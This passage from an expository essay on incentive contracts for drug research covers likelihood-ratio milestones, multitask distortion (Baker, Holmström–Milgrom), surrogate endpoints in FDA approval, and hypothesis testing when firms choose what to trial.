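pH·b − c ≥ pL·b.

The smallest sufficient bonus is therefore c/(pH − pL). A company that works collects it with probability pH, so the foundation's expected cost is

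pH·c/(pH − pL) = c/(1 − 1/ℓ),

where ℓ = pH/pL is the likelihood ratio. Suppose effort costs $1 million and the foundation can choose between two milestones.

| Milestone | Chance with effort | Chance without | Likelihood ratio | Smallest bonus | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | $3.33 million | $3.00 million |
| Rare | 20% | 2% | 10 | $5.56 million | $1.11 million |

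The rare milestone costs much less, even though its bonus is larger and effort raises its probability by only 18 percentage points, compared with 30 for the easy milestone. An idle company would meet the easy milestone 60% of the time and collect an expected $2 million, so a company must earn a rent of at least $2 million to be willing to work hard. With the rare milestone, the rent is only $0.11 million.

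Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, prove in a general setting that if the agent does not mind risk and has no money to lose, the cheapest contract pays only for results with the highest likelihood ratio. A partial success that is good evidence of effort still earns nothing if another result is better evidence.

The same arithmetic shows how much a noisy signal is worth. Suppose an inspector approves 51% of hard-working companies and 50% of idle ones, whatever the result of the trial. If the foundation pays for the rare milestone only when the inspector also approves, the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 10.2 and the expected cost falls by about $2,400, so the inspection is worth having only if it costs less than that. The bonus also has to rise to $10.9 million, because about half of the companies that reach the milestone no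 longer receive it.

The easy milestone is expensive only because the company has no money at stake. Failure to meet it is fairly strong evidence of idleness, since an idle company fails 40% of the time and a hard-working one 10%. If the company could post a bond of $3.33 million, the foundation could pay a fee of $1.33 million and keep the bond after a failure. A hard-working company would then expect to come out $1 million ahead, which just covers the cost of its effort, and an idle one would expect to gain nothing. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* similarly distinguishes "star" roles, which are suited to large rewards for success, from "guardian" roles, which are suited to severe punishment for failure.

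Risk aversion weakens the case for the rare milestone, because it offers a large payment that the company will probably never get. Suppose the company starts with nothing, and effort reduces its satisfaction by as much as a guaranteed $1 million would increase it. The table shows what happens as extra money adds less and less satisfaction.

| Satisfaction from a payment of w | Easy milestone, expected cost | Rare milestone, expected cost | Rare milestone, bonus |
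|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to w | $3.0 million | $1.1 million | $5.6 million |
| Proportional to the square root of w | $10.0 million | $6.2 million | $30.9 million |
| Proportional to the cube root of w | $33.3 million | $34.3 million | $171 million |

In the last row, the easy milestone is slightly cheaper. The costs are so high partly because this company has no savings. An investor with stakes in many companies is probably close to the first row, and a founder who has put everything into one compound is further down. The payer's resources matter too, because a promise of $171 million is worthless if the foundation does not have the money.

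### A contract as a hypothesis test

Statisticians face a similar problem when they decide which of two explanations for their data is correct. In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) prove that the two problems are the same for one kind of contract. In one of their examples, a hospital hires a firm to train a machine-learning model to decide whether patients need a hospital bed or outpatient treatment. The firm can save money by using fewer labelled examples, and the hospital cannot see how many it used. But the hospital can test the model on a separate set of cases and pay according to the number of correct answers.

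If the firm chooses between a small and a large training set, the contract that needs the smallest budget pays a fixed sum B for every score that is at least as likely with the large set as with the small one. It pays nothing for any other score. The sum is

B = (c2 − c1)/d,

where c2 − c1 is the extra cost of the large set and d is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart the two distributions of scores are. It is zero if they are identical and one if they do not overlap.

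The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, gives the same rule for choosing between two hypotheses. The hospital can mistakenly pay a firm that cut corners or refuse to pay one that did the work. The rule minimises the sum of the probabilities of these two mistakes, which equals 1 − d. A test that separates the two kinds of firm more reliably therefore needs a smaller budget. If higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios, the firm gets B when its model's score reaches a threshold.

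The smallest budget here means the smallest maximum payment, which may not have the lowest expected cost. For a milestone that the company either meets or misses, d is pH − pL, and B is the smallest bonus in the earlier table. By this standard the easy milestone is cheaper, at $3.33 million against $5.56 million. A payer with a fixed sum for a single project would care about this figure, while one that funds many projects would care more about the average cost.

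The two standards can lead to very different contracts. In an example from Saig and colleagues, a model answers 15 test cases, getting each one right with probability 80% if the firm did the work, which costs $1 million, and 50% if it did not. The contract with the smallest budget pays $1.27 million for 10 or more correct answers, at an expected cost of $1.19 million. The contract with the lowest expected cost, barely above $1 million, pays only for a perfect score. It must offer $28.4 million, because even a firm that does the work has only a 3.5% chance of getting paid. A slightly risk-averse firm might turn that contract down, and a longer test would make a perfect score even less likely.

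With more than two levels of effort, a threshold is still best if higher scores are always stronger evidence of effort and extra effort brings diminishing returns. Saig and colleagues tested how often thresholds work when these conditions might not hold, using simulations based on a public database of learning curves, which record how a model's accuracy improves as its training set grows. A threshold contract was optimal in more than 85% of cases, and simple contracts generally needed less than 1% more money than the best possible contract. Larger test sets reduced the necessary budget. The budget could also differ greatly between two training methods that reached the same accuracy with the same number of examples, because a small training set was easier to detect from test scores under one method than under the other.

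In other simulations, the client had to estimate the learning curve from a small pilot dataset. If the client underestimated how accurate the model would be, the final accuracy fell gradually as the error grew. But even a slight overestimate could make the firm give up and use the smallest training set available.

The rare milestone carries a similar danger. A bonus of $5.56 million is just enough to keep a company working if a hard-working company succeeds 20% of the time. If the true figure is 18%, the company does better by staying idle, and the foundation gets almost nothing. A bonus of $6.5 million would have kept the company working. A payer who is unsure of the odds should therefore risk setting the bonus too high rather than too low. The firms in the simulations knew all the odds and cared only about profit, so real ones might not give up so abruptly.

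### Punishments for extreme results

Relying on the likelihood ratio can also lead to a contract that nobody would sign. In an example by the economist James Mirrlees, which Holmström discusses, the result equals effort plus an error that follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose hard work raises the average result from 0 to 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. The principal pays a flat salary but punishes any result below −3. An idle agent then has about a 1 in 740 chance of being punished, and a hard-working one about 1 in 32,000.

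The punishment has to be about 760 times as bad for the agent as the extra effort. But a hard-working agent is punished so rarely that, on average, the punishment it bears is only 2.4% as bad as the effort. If the principal punishes only scores below −5, that average falls to about 0.35%, although the punishment must be 3.5 million times as bad as the effort. By continuing to lower the threshold and make the punishment harsher, the principal can get as close as it likes to the outcome it would achieve if it could see effort directly.

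It never quite gets there, so this problem has no best contract. Holmström's formula also fails for very low scores, because the right-hand side would have to be negative and the left-hand side never is. This happens because, under a bell curve, very low scores are rare for everyone but so much rarer for hard-working agents that they become overwhelming evidence of idleness.

Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It assumes that the principal can always find a worse punishment, but limited liability caps what a company can lose. The principal must also know the exact probabilities of very rare events. Suppose a clerical error produces a score below −3 once in a thousand trials, however hard the agent works. The likelihood ratio for punishment then falls from 43 to about 2.3, and most of the hard-working agents who are punished are punished because of the error. Mirrlees's example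 later prompted Holmström and Paul Milgrom to look for conditions under which pay that rises in a straight line with output is best.

### When a better result is weaker evidence

The formula guarantees at least as much pay for a better result only if the likelihood ratio rises with the result, a condition economists call the monotone likelihood ratio property. This property holds for many standard distributions, but it can fail even when hard work always improves the result.

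Suppose nobody knows whether the protein that the company's compound acts on is an easy or a hard target. An idle company gets a score of about 10 if the target is easy and about 4 if it is hard. Effort adds one point in either case, so a hard-working company gets about 11 or about 5. If measurement error is small, a score of 10 probably comes from an idle company with an easy target, and a score of 5 from a hard-working company with a hard one. The formula therefore pays more for 5 than for 10.

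Such a contract would fail in practice, because a company that scored 10 could spoil its own result to collect the higher payment. If the agent can destroy output, the principal must ensure that pay never falls as results improve. A better remedy, if the foundation can afford it, is to find out how hard the target was, perhaps from the results of other companies working on the same protein. It could then compare a score of 10 with the 11 it should expect from hard work on an easy target. The target's difficulty is not evidence of effort by itself, but it changes what the score implies about effort, so it passes the test of the informativeness principle.

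### Signals that lose their value under limited liability

The informativeness principle assumes that the principal can adjust pay after any result, but the principal cannot cut pay that is already zero. In an example by Chaigneau and colleagues, a project succeeds two times in three if the agent works and one time in four if it does not. There is also a second signal, such as an audit of the laboratory's notebooks. After a failure, good and bad audits are equally likely if the agent worked, but a bad audit is twice as likely as a good one if it did not. After a success, the two are equally likely whether or not the agent worked.

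The audit is informative about effort, but it adds nothing to the contract. The best contract pays 2.4 times the cost of effort for a success and nothing for a failure, so a bad audit after a failure cannot reduce the payment. In this setting, a signal has value only if it is informative about effort after a result the principal would pay for. Holmström pointed out in 1979 that a principal could save money by investigating only bad results. When the agent's pay cannot fall below zero, the principal should investigate successes instead. The foundation may still want to know why a trial failed, but to choose the next project rather than to set the company's pay.

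The principal may also be unable to pay out more than the project earns. In that case, if higher output is always stronger evidence of effort, the best contract gives the agent all the earnings when output is above a threshold and nothing when it is below. Extra signals then matter only for results near the threshold, because pay elsewhere is already as low or as high as it can go. Chaigneau and colleagues suggest that this may explain why companies do not always adjust executives' pay for luck after very good or very bad years.

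*Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) shows that a more accurate measure can weaken incentives when the threshold for payment is high. Suppose a hard-working company scores 1 on average, an idle one scores 0, and the foundation pays a bonus for any score above 3. With a standard deviation of 1, hard work raises the chance of the bonus from 0.1% to 2.3%. If a larger trial halves the standard deviation, the chance falls to 0.003% even for a hard-working company, so it has almost no reason to make the effort. With the threshold at 0.5, the same improvement would increase the difference hard work makes from 38 to 68 percentage points. The payer can lower the threshold to restore the incentive, but this raises the cost of pay. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau and Edmans, 2013), reports that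 the gain from a more precise measure falls towards zero as the target rises.

A payer can also move the bar in response to other information, but good news about the agent does not always justify a lower bar. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, give the example of a firm with few competitors. Having few competitors is evidence of effort, because the manager may have driven others out with better products. But it also makes good results easier to achieve, so the same profit is weaker evidence of effort. If this second effect is stronger, the manager should face a higher bar.

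These calculations also depend on what the agent would do if it did not work hard. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, note that in drug discovery, going from high to very high effort may raise the chance of success far more than going from low to moderate effort. The agent may then be tempted mainly to do very little, and a signal that detects slightly reduced effort would be useless. In another of their examples, the agent can work on a project within the firm's expertise, do very little, or pursue a "pie-in-the-sky" project that interests it but will probably fail. A record of hours in the office is evidence against idleness, but an agent absorbed in its own project would spend just as long there. To deter the agent from pursuing that project, the principal needs to audit what it has been working on.

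## When the milestone is not what the payer values

So far, the likelihood ratio has mostly compared a company that works with one that does little. But a company that works hard also has to choose what to work on. To improve patients' breathing, it could look for a way to stop the scarring in their lungs or add an ingredient that opens the airways for a few hours. Only the first is likely to keep them alive. If a breathing test had no error and its score rose with every hour of work, it would be perfect evidence of effort, but a payer who relied on it would pay just as much for the added ingredient.

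### Baker's model

George Baker set out the standard model of this problem in 1992 and developed it further in 2002. The agent divides its effort among several activities, e = (e1, e2, …). One more unit of activity i adds pi to the principal's value and gi to the measure, so

value = p·e = p1e1 + p2e2 + …
measure = g·e = g1e1 + g2e2 + …

Effort costs the agent |e|²/2, where |e|² = e1² + e2² + …. The agent receives a bonus of α for each unit of the measure, plus or minus a fixed fee that divides the gains between the two sides. Both sides are risk-neutral.

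One more unit of activity i earns the agent αgi and costs it ei, so the agent chooses e = αg. The surplus, which is value minus the cost of effort, is then

α(p·g) − ½α²|g|²,

and the rate that makes it largest is

α* = p·g / |g|².

If the principal could choose the agent's effort directly, it would set e = p and create a surplus of ½|p|². At the rate α*, the surplus is (p·g)²/2|g|². Dividing the second by the first gives the share that survives:

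(p·g)² / (|p|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between p and g when we draw them as arrows.

The principal wants the agent to go to the tip of the arrow p, but the agent only moves along the arrow g, and the bonus rate determines how far. The surplus lost is half the square of the distance between where the agent stops and the tip of p, so the best rate stops the agent at the point on its line nearest that tip. If the arrows are 30 degrees apart, the best rate yields three quarters of the ideal surplus. At 45 degrees it yields half, and at 60 degrees a quarter. If they are at right angles, the best bonus is zero. Whatever the angle, a bonus at twice the best rate leaves no surplus.

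Holmström gives a simple case in which the value is e1 and the measure is e1 + e2. The first activity is the real work, and the second, which he calls manipulation, only raises the measure. The vectors p = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so α* = ½. If one unit of value is $100 million, the figures are as follows.

| Bonus rate | Value created | Cost of useful work | Cost of useless work | Surplus |
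|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (no useless work) | $100 million | $50 million | 0 | $50 million |
| ¼ | $25 million | $3.1 million | $3.1 million | $18.8 million |
| ½ | $50 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | 0 |

At a rate of 1, the company does all the useful work the foundation wants, then spends the same amount again on work that helps nobody. The bonus is $200 million for a drug worth $100 million. A rate of 1 was ideal when there was only one kind of effort and the agent did not mind risk.

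A more precise trial would not help here, because the measure already has no error. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, separate the two problems in a version of the model with noise and a risk-averse agent. The best rate becomes

α* = p·g / (|g|² + rσ²),

where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the measure. If rσ² is 2 in Holmström's case, the best rate is a quarter. Better measurement can raise it towards a half but never above. To do better than that, the foundation would need a second measure that responds differently to the two activities, such as a scan that shows scarring.

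The model also offers an explanation of Goodhart's law. Kaarbøe and Olsen cite Baker's example of a school system that gives standardised tests but does not use the scores to motivate teachers. A bonus for higher scores would make teachers shift their effort in the direction g, and we cannot infer that direction from the past correlation between scores and learning.

Kaarbøe and Olsen add that the distortion may persist without the bonus. Teachers may still teach to the test if good scores make them look talented and lead to promotion. Similarly, a biotechnology company on a flat fee would still want a good breathing result to show its next investor. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, an employer may do better by committing to promote people on verifiable results alone. It will sometimes promote the wrong person, but workers will stop trying to impress it in ways that have little value.

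### Why a perfectly measured task may deserve weak pay

In Baker's model, more work on one activity does not make another more costly. In practice they compete for the same people and the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how this changes the best bonus. Suppose the foundation can measure work on the trial perfectly and cannot measure work on long-term safety at all. The best rate for the trial is then

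α = B1 − dB2,

where B1 is the value of one more unit of trial work, B2 is the value of one more unit of safety work, and d is the amount of safety work the company drops for each extra unit of trial work. If B1 is $1 million, B2 is $1.5 million and d is a half, the best rate is $250,000, a quarter of what the trial work is worth. If d is 0.8, the formula gives a negative number. The company could always do worse on the trial at no cost, so the foundation should pay no bonus for it.

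The number d can also be negative. If careful trial work makes safety problems easier to spot, the company will do more of both, so the bonus should exceed the direct value of the trial work.

The most extreme result concerns a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. Any time he spends on speed is taken from care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate on the measure, the best has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind risk. With a fixed wage, he works for as long as he is content to and divides his time as the homeowner asks, but any bonus for speed, however small, makes him spend all his time on speed.

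This proof depends on the builder's willingness to do some work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, which is plausible for a staff scientist but less so for a company whose investors expect a return. The proof also assumes that the tasks are perfect substitutes. When they compete less directly, the payer should weaken the bonus rather than abolish it. Holmström notes that if there is a rough measure of care, the payer must reward both tasks equally strongly, or the builder will neglect one. Both bonuses must then be fairly weak, because the measure of care is noisy.

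The evidence is mixed. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which found that difficulty in measuring each salesperson's sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales staff rather than use independent agents. They also note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. The theory predicts both patterns, because independent sellers and franchisees own what they build up and so have reason to look after it. But the firms chose these arrangements themselves and may have had other reasons for doing so.

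Rewarding an imperfect measure can still benefit the payer. *Inefficient Incentive Provision in Multitask Jobs* reports a field experiment in which a restaurant company paid waiters a bonus for each customer they served, on top of their wages and tips. Waiters earned 10% more, the company's short-run profit rose by at least 49%, and there was no discernible long-run loss, even though waiters might have been expected to hurry customers out and drive them away for good. The company nevertheless went back to its old contract. Tips may help explain the result, because they already rewarded good service, which the bonus did not cover. Gibbs finds that firms seem to create this kind of balance deliberately, with second and third bonuses that encourage cooperation and discourage manipulation of the main measure, and with discretionary awards.

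A drug milestone usually comes with nothing like a tip from patients. Those in a twelve-week trial, for example, cannot reward the company for how they will feel in five years.

### Paying for evidence of value instead of effort

Under the informativeness principle, a measure belongs in the contract if it reveals more about what the agent did. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021) conclude almost the opposite in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*. They find that pay should follow the payer's own objective and should not depend on likelihood ratios.

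The disagreement comes from one assumption about what the agent controls. In Holmström's 1979 model, the agent chooses a level of effort, and effort shifts a probability distribution of fixed shape. For example, working harder may move a bell curve to the right, but the agent cannot make it lopsided or cut off its left tail. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun assume that the agent can choose the entire joint distribution of everything the payer values and everything the payer can measure. The agent can make any combination of results more or less likely, at a cost.

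With that much freedom, a result is no longer evidence for or against effort in general. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2022), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, point out that for any result, some ways of departing from the plan would make it more common and others would make it rarer. The contract instead has to stop the agent from moving probability from one result to another. In their simplest example, a project either succeeds or fails, and the agent chooses the probability of success, q, at a cost c(q). The payer gets the q it wants by setting

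u(w1) = c′(q) + u(w0),

where w1 and w0 are the payments for success and failure and u is the agent's satisfaction from money. The extra reward for success equals the marginal cost of making success more likely.

The general result also removes an oddity of the older theory, in which a company with an easy target could earn less for scoring 10 than for scoring 5. If better distributions of results cost more to produce, pay never falls as results improve. If the company could earn more at 5 than at 10, it would shift probability from 10 to 5, which is also cheaper.

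The two approaches lead to different advice about the foundation's bonus. In Holmström's model, a risk-averse company that cannot influence the size of the improvement in breathing should get the same bonus whether the improvement is small or large. If the company can influence it, for example by refining the dose, the foundation should pay more for a large improvement. An audit of laboratory notebooks can help in Holmström's model because tidy notebooks are evidence of work. A company with complete control could keep tidy notebooks regardless of the quality of its science, so the audit would be useful only if, given the trial result, it helped the foundation predict how long patients would live.

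Bonham and Riggs-Cragun divide the contract into three steps for a payer that cannot measure what it values. The payer estimates each thing it values from the available data, adds up the estimates using its own weights, and pays on the total. A foundation that values a year of life twice as much as a year of easier breathing should give it twice the weight, even if survival is harder to measure. Under an earlier result by Banker and Datar, the payer would instead give more weight to measures that were more precise or more sensitive to effort. The payer also has to allow for the agent's attempts to inflate the data. In Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's model, it does so by giving less credit than the agent would get from the raw figures.

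Bonham and Riggs-Cragun offer their result as an explanation for bonuses tied to totals such as revenue and net income, which ignore differences in precision between the items. The explanation fits, but firms may also use such totals because they are convenient and familiar. Georgiadis and colleagues object that the cost function Bonham and Riggs-Cragun use does not always make a better distribution more expensive. Their own model does not need that function, and pay in it also does not follow the evidence of effort, but instead follows the agent's marginal cost.

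A drug company is somewhere between the two assumptions. It cannot choose whether a molecule extends life, but it has a good deal of control over a trial result because it chooses the patients, dose, comparison treatment and length of follow-up. Holmström's assumption therefore seems to fit early laboratory research better, and Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's seems to fit a late-stage trial better.

*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) compares measures in a way that works under either assumption. Suppose the compound may be useless, may relieve symptoms, or may extend life. In each case, the trial has some chance of success, and all that matters to the company is the expected payment, which is that chance multiplied by the bonus. If a compound that relieves symptoms and one that extends life both have an 80% chance of passing, a bonus of $50 million gives an expected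 payment of $40 million for either. Raising the bonus to $500 million would not give the company any more reason to prefer extending life.

Xia proves that one measure can always induce at least as many actions as another if and only if it can produce every pattern of expected payments the other can. If the agent has no money to lose, a cost comparison counts only the patterns the payer can create without fines. A measure that can separate symptom relief from longer life only through fines is therefore no use to the foundation if the company has no money to pay them.

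### Surrogate endpoints in drug approval

Regulators face this choice of measure whenever a drug company proposes a trial. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, usually how long they live and how they feel. In cancer trials, common surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink and progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and to require further trials afterwards. Approval allows the company to sell the drug, so it has the same effect on incentives as a very large milestone payment.

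In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test of a surrogate. A surrogate passes if, once we know its result, knowing which treatment a patient received does not help us predict survival any better. This resembles the informativeness principle, with the treatment in place of the agent's effort. Passing the test is much harder than showing a correlation. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer because they were healthier to begin with, and a drug that shrinks tumours may also damage the heart.

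The best-known failure comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had been shown to suppress, then gave half of them a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the measure but increased deaths, which in Baker's terms means the angle between the measure and the value was more than 90 degrees.

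Results for cancer drugs have usually been less dramatic. In 2015 Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad examined the 54 cancer drug approvals that the FDA had granted from 2008 to 2012, 36 of them based on a surrogate. After a median of 4.4 years, later trials had shown a survival benefit for 5 of the 36 and had failed to show one for 18. The effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff looked at 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of the drugs lengthened or improved patients' lives. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least 9 had gained it without such evidence.

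Some of the other drugs may still be useful despite these figures. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides some of its effect on survival, and many trials are too small to detect a modest gain. But the successes are too few for a payer to treat a surrogate result as equivalent to longer survival.

The measure can also improve while patients die sooner. In the BELLINI trial, the leukaemia drug venetoclax raised progression-free survival from 11.5 to 22.4 months in patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In March 2019 the FDA warned that 21% of the patients on venetoclax had died, compared with 11% on placebo. A company with a milestone for progression-free survival would still have been paid.

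### The case for an early proxy

If regulators accepted only survival as a measure of benefit, however, companies might never start some kinds of research. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams made this argument in 2015 in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* They compare a privately funded three-year trial of a drug for advanced prostate cancer with a publicly funded 18-year trial of a treatment for early prostate cancer. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a company that files as its trial begins would have 17 years of protected sales left after the shorter trial and two after the longer one, before any extension.

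Budish, Roin and Williams find this pattern across cancer research. Companies run far more trials for cancers that kill quickly than for those in which patients survive for years, and the pattern is weaker in publicly funded trials. Blood cancers are an exception. Regulators have long accepted a surrogate for them based on blood counts and bone marrow, and companies do not neglect patients with longer survival in the same way. Budish, Roin and Williams extrapolate from this to estimate that Americans diagnosed with other cancers in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because those cancers lacked early endpoints. The estimate assumes that equally good surrogates could exist for other cancers, which is far from certain.

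A rough calculation with Baker's model shows that even a poorly aligned early proxy can be worth using. Suppose a survival milestone is perfectly aligned but pays out after 18 years, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. A reward equal to the full value is then worth 18% of that value today, so the company does 18% of the ideal work. If the foundation cares about patients equally whenever they live, this produces about a third of the ideal surplus. A proxy that paid immediately would do better if its angle were less than about 55 degrees. A patient foundation could instead offer a bigger reward for survival, but the company would have to believe the money would still be there in 18 years.

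The argument for surrogates is therefore strongest for early disease and prevention, where survival trials take longest. Yet companies have often used surrogates for advanced cancers, in which patients do not live long and a survival trial is fairly quick. Emerson Chen, Prasad and colleagues estimated in 2019 that surrogates shortened cancer drug studies by about 11 months, a small gain for a measure that often fails to predict survival.

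The choice is hard in multiple myeloma. Many patients now live for years after diagnosis, so waiting for survival results delays new drugs considerably. In April 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 12–0 that the absence of detectable cancer cells in the bone marrow was a reasonable surrogate for accelerated approval. Venetoclax had also improved that measure in the BELLINI trial.

### Hiring people who care about what the measure misses

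A payer who is stuck with a poor measure can also choose a different kind of agent. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue that it may be better to hire someone who cares more than the payer does about whatever is badly measured than someone who shares the payer's priorities exactly.

In their model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two activities. Suppose the foundation employs a research director who can spend money on trials, whose results are well measured, or on long-term safety, which is badly measured. The director knows more than the foundation about what each dollar will achieve. She would prefer to spend a share m on trials, and dislikes moving away from it. With bonuses b1 for measured trial results and b2 for measured safety, she spends

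a = m + (b1s1 − b2s2)/c

on trials. Here s1 and s2 are the amounts by which spending on each activity would raise its measure this year, which only she knows and which average one, and c is the strength of her dislike.

If b1 is 3, b2 is 1 and c is 10, her bonuses add 20 percentage points on average to the share she spends on trials. A director who agrees with the foundation that half the money should go to trials would spend 70% on them. One who privately thinks trials deserve only 30% would spend half.

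The foundation could instead make the bonuses equal by cutting b1 to 1, but the director would then respond only a third as strongly to what she knows about the trials. Raising b2 to 3 would also make them equal, but she would then chase the safety figures in years when they were easy to improve, whether or not patients became safer. Giving the easily measured task and the badly measured one to different people, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, would not help either, because there is only one budget to divide. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that a director with the payer's priorities is best if she has no private knowledge, or if the measures are either perfect or worthless.

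*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) makes the argument about companies that pursue both profit and social impact. Many such companies proclaim a mission but tie executives' pay almost entirely to the share price, which critics take as a sign that the mission is insincere. In the model, a sincere company would do the same. It would hire a manager who cares a great deal about impact, then use strong profit incentives to stop her from giving up too much profit for it. Hospitals that tie their chief executives' pay mainly to financial results could be following this logic, or they could simply care about money, and the pay contract alone is not enough to tell which.

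Bénabou and Tirole predict otherwise in a 2016 model that Chaigneau and colleagues discuss. Employers in the model cannot see how much each worker cares about the unmeasured task, and the workers who care most choose contracts whose profit incentives are often weaker than other workers' and never stronger. A foundation choosing between biotechnology companies is in a similar position, since every founder will claim to care about patients. Chaigneau and colleagues consider managers who signal their motives through donations, volunteering and past decisions, and find that in some markets these signals exaggerate the differences between the managers.

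## When the agent chooses what to test: false positives

A company may run a trial of a compound that it knows probably does not work. A useless drug sometimes passes by luck, so a large enough reward for passing can make the trial worth running. The company fakes nothing and may work hard throughout, but the foundation cannot see how good the company believed the compound was when it decided to run the trial.

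### A useless drug and a large reward

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using a trial that costs the company $10 million. A useless drug passes 5% of the time and a useful one 80% of the time, and each company knows which kind it has. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect only $5 million from the $10 million trial, so it doesn't run one, and every drug that passes is useful. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million, so it runs the trial.

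The share of approved drugs that are useless depends on how many useless candidates there are for each useful one. Suppose there are 20. If companies test all 21 drugs, an average of one useless drug (5% of 20) and 0.8 useful drugs will pass, so 56% of approved drugs (1/1.8) will be useless. The change in the reward causes this even though the test is as accurate as before.

A company with a useless drug stays out if

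αR ≤ C,

where α is the drug's chance of passing, R the reward and C the company's cost. In the example, the largest safe reward is $200 million. When the problem was hidden effort, a payer who was unsure of the odds did better to set the bonus too high than too low. That advice holds only below this limit, because a larger reward also attracts companies the payer would rather not hear from.

A foundation that wants to offer $1 billion can make the test stricter instead. If only 0.5% of useless drugs passed, the companies testing them would again lose $5 million on average. But if the test statistic follows a bell curve and the trial stays the same size, the pass rate for useful drugs falls from 80% to about 46%. A larger trial would bring it back to 80%, and if the company pays for the extra patients, the higher cost also discourages bluffing. Reimbursing part of the trial's cost makes bluffing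 more attractive. If the foundation reimbursed $8 million of the $10 million, the largest safe reward under the original test would fall from $200 million to $40 million.

Few companies know for certain that a drug is useless. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, study companies that have only an estimate, q, of the probability that it is. With a reward of $100 million, a company that doesn't mind risk enters if

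100 × [0.05q + 0.8(1 − q)] ≥ 10,

which is true whenever q is at most 93%. A company that gives its drug a one-in-15 chance of working will therefore run the trial. If every applicant were that doubtful, 47% of the approved drugs would be useless, even though the reward is low enough to keep out anyone certain of failure. By the formula of Shi and colleagues, this is the worst the payer can face at these figures. To lower the limit to 10%, the foundation would have to cut the reward to about $31 million. Companies that dislike risk need better odds before they enter, which helps the payer.

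### How strict should a drug regulator be?

Bates and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to three simplified versions of the FDA's approval rules, assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total. This is low for a late-stage programme, but a company that knew its drug was a placebo would choose the cheapest trials it could. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit at which testing a placebo breaks even |
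|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant at the usual 5% level | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial, significant at the 1% level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Two trials, at least one significant at the 5% level | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The two-trial rule therefore deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs in history, while the loosest rule does not deter it for ordinary ones. The loosest rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out other deterrents. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, patients may sue, and a company that sells placebos will lose its reputation. They also cite a 2016 analysis by the economist Aleksey Tetenov, which used higher trial costs and concluded that a false-positive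 rate of up to 15% would be safe for an average drug.

A strict rule can also keep useful drugs out. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets the company choose both whether to enter and how many patients to enrol, and also counts useful drugs that never reach the market as errors. In the model, a company whose drug is worse than existing treatments runs the smallest trial the rules allow, because chance affects the result of a small trial more. At the critical threshold, a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments would break even, and companies with worse drugs stay out. Making the threshold any stricter excludes only useful drugs, so the best threshold is never stricter than the critical one.

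When a regulator loosens the threshold, companies with slightly useful drugs start to enter trials, and many of those drugs fail. The failure rate among useful drugs in trials can therefore rise even as more useful drugs reach patients, so the regulator may find the improvement hard to see in its own records.

The critical threshold is approximately the company's cost divided by its revenue, and Hossain and colleagues estimate it from rough public figures. For heart drugs, they use a median fixed cost of $141 million and median revenue of about $3.6 billion, which gives roughly 4%. They conclude that the customary 5% is close to ideal at median revenues, and that a cancer drug expected to earn $5 billion should face a threshold between 10% and 20%.

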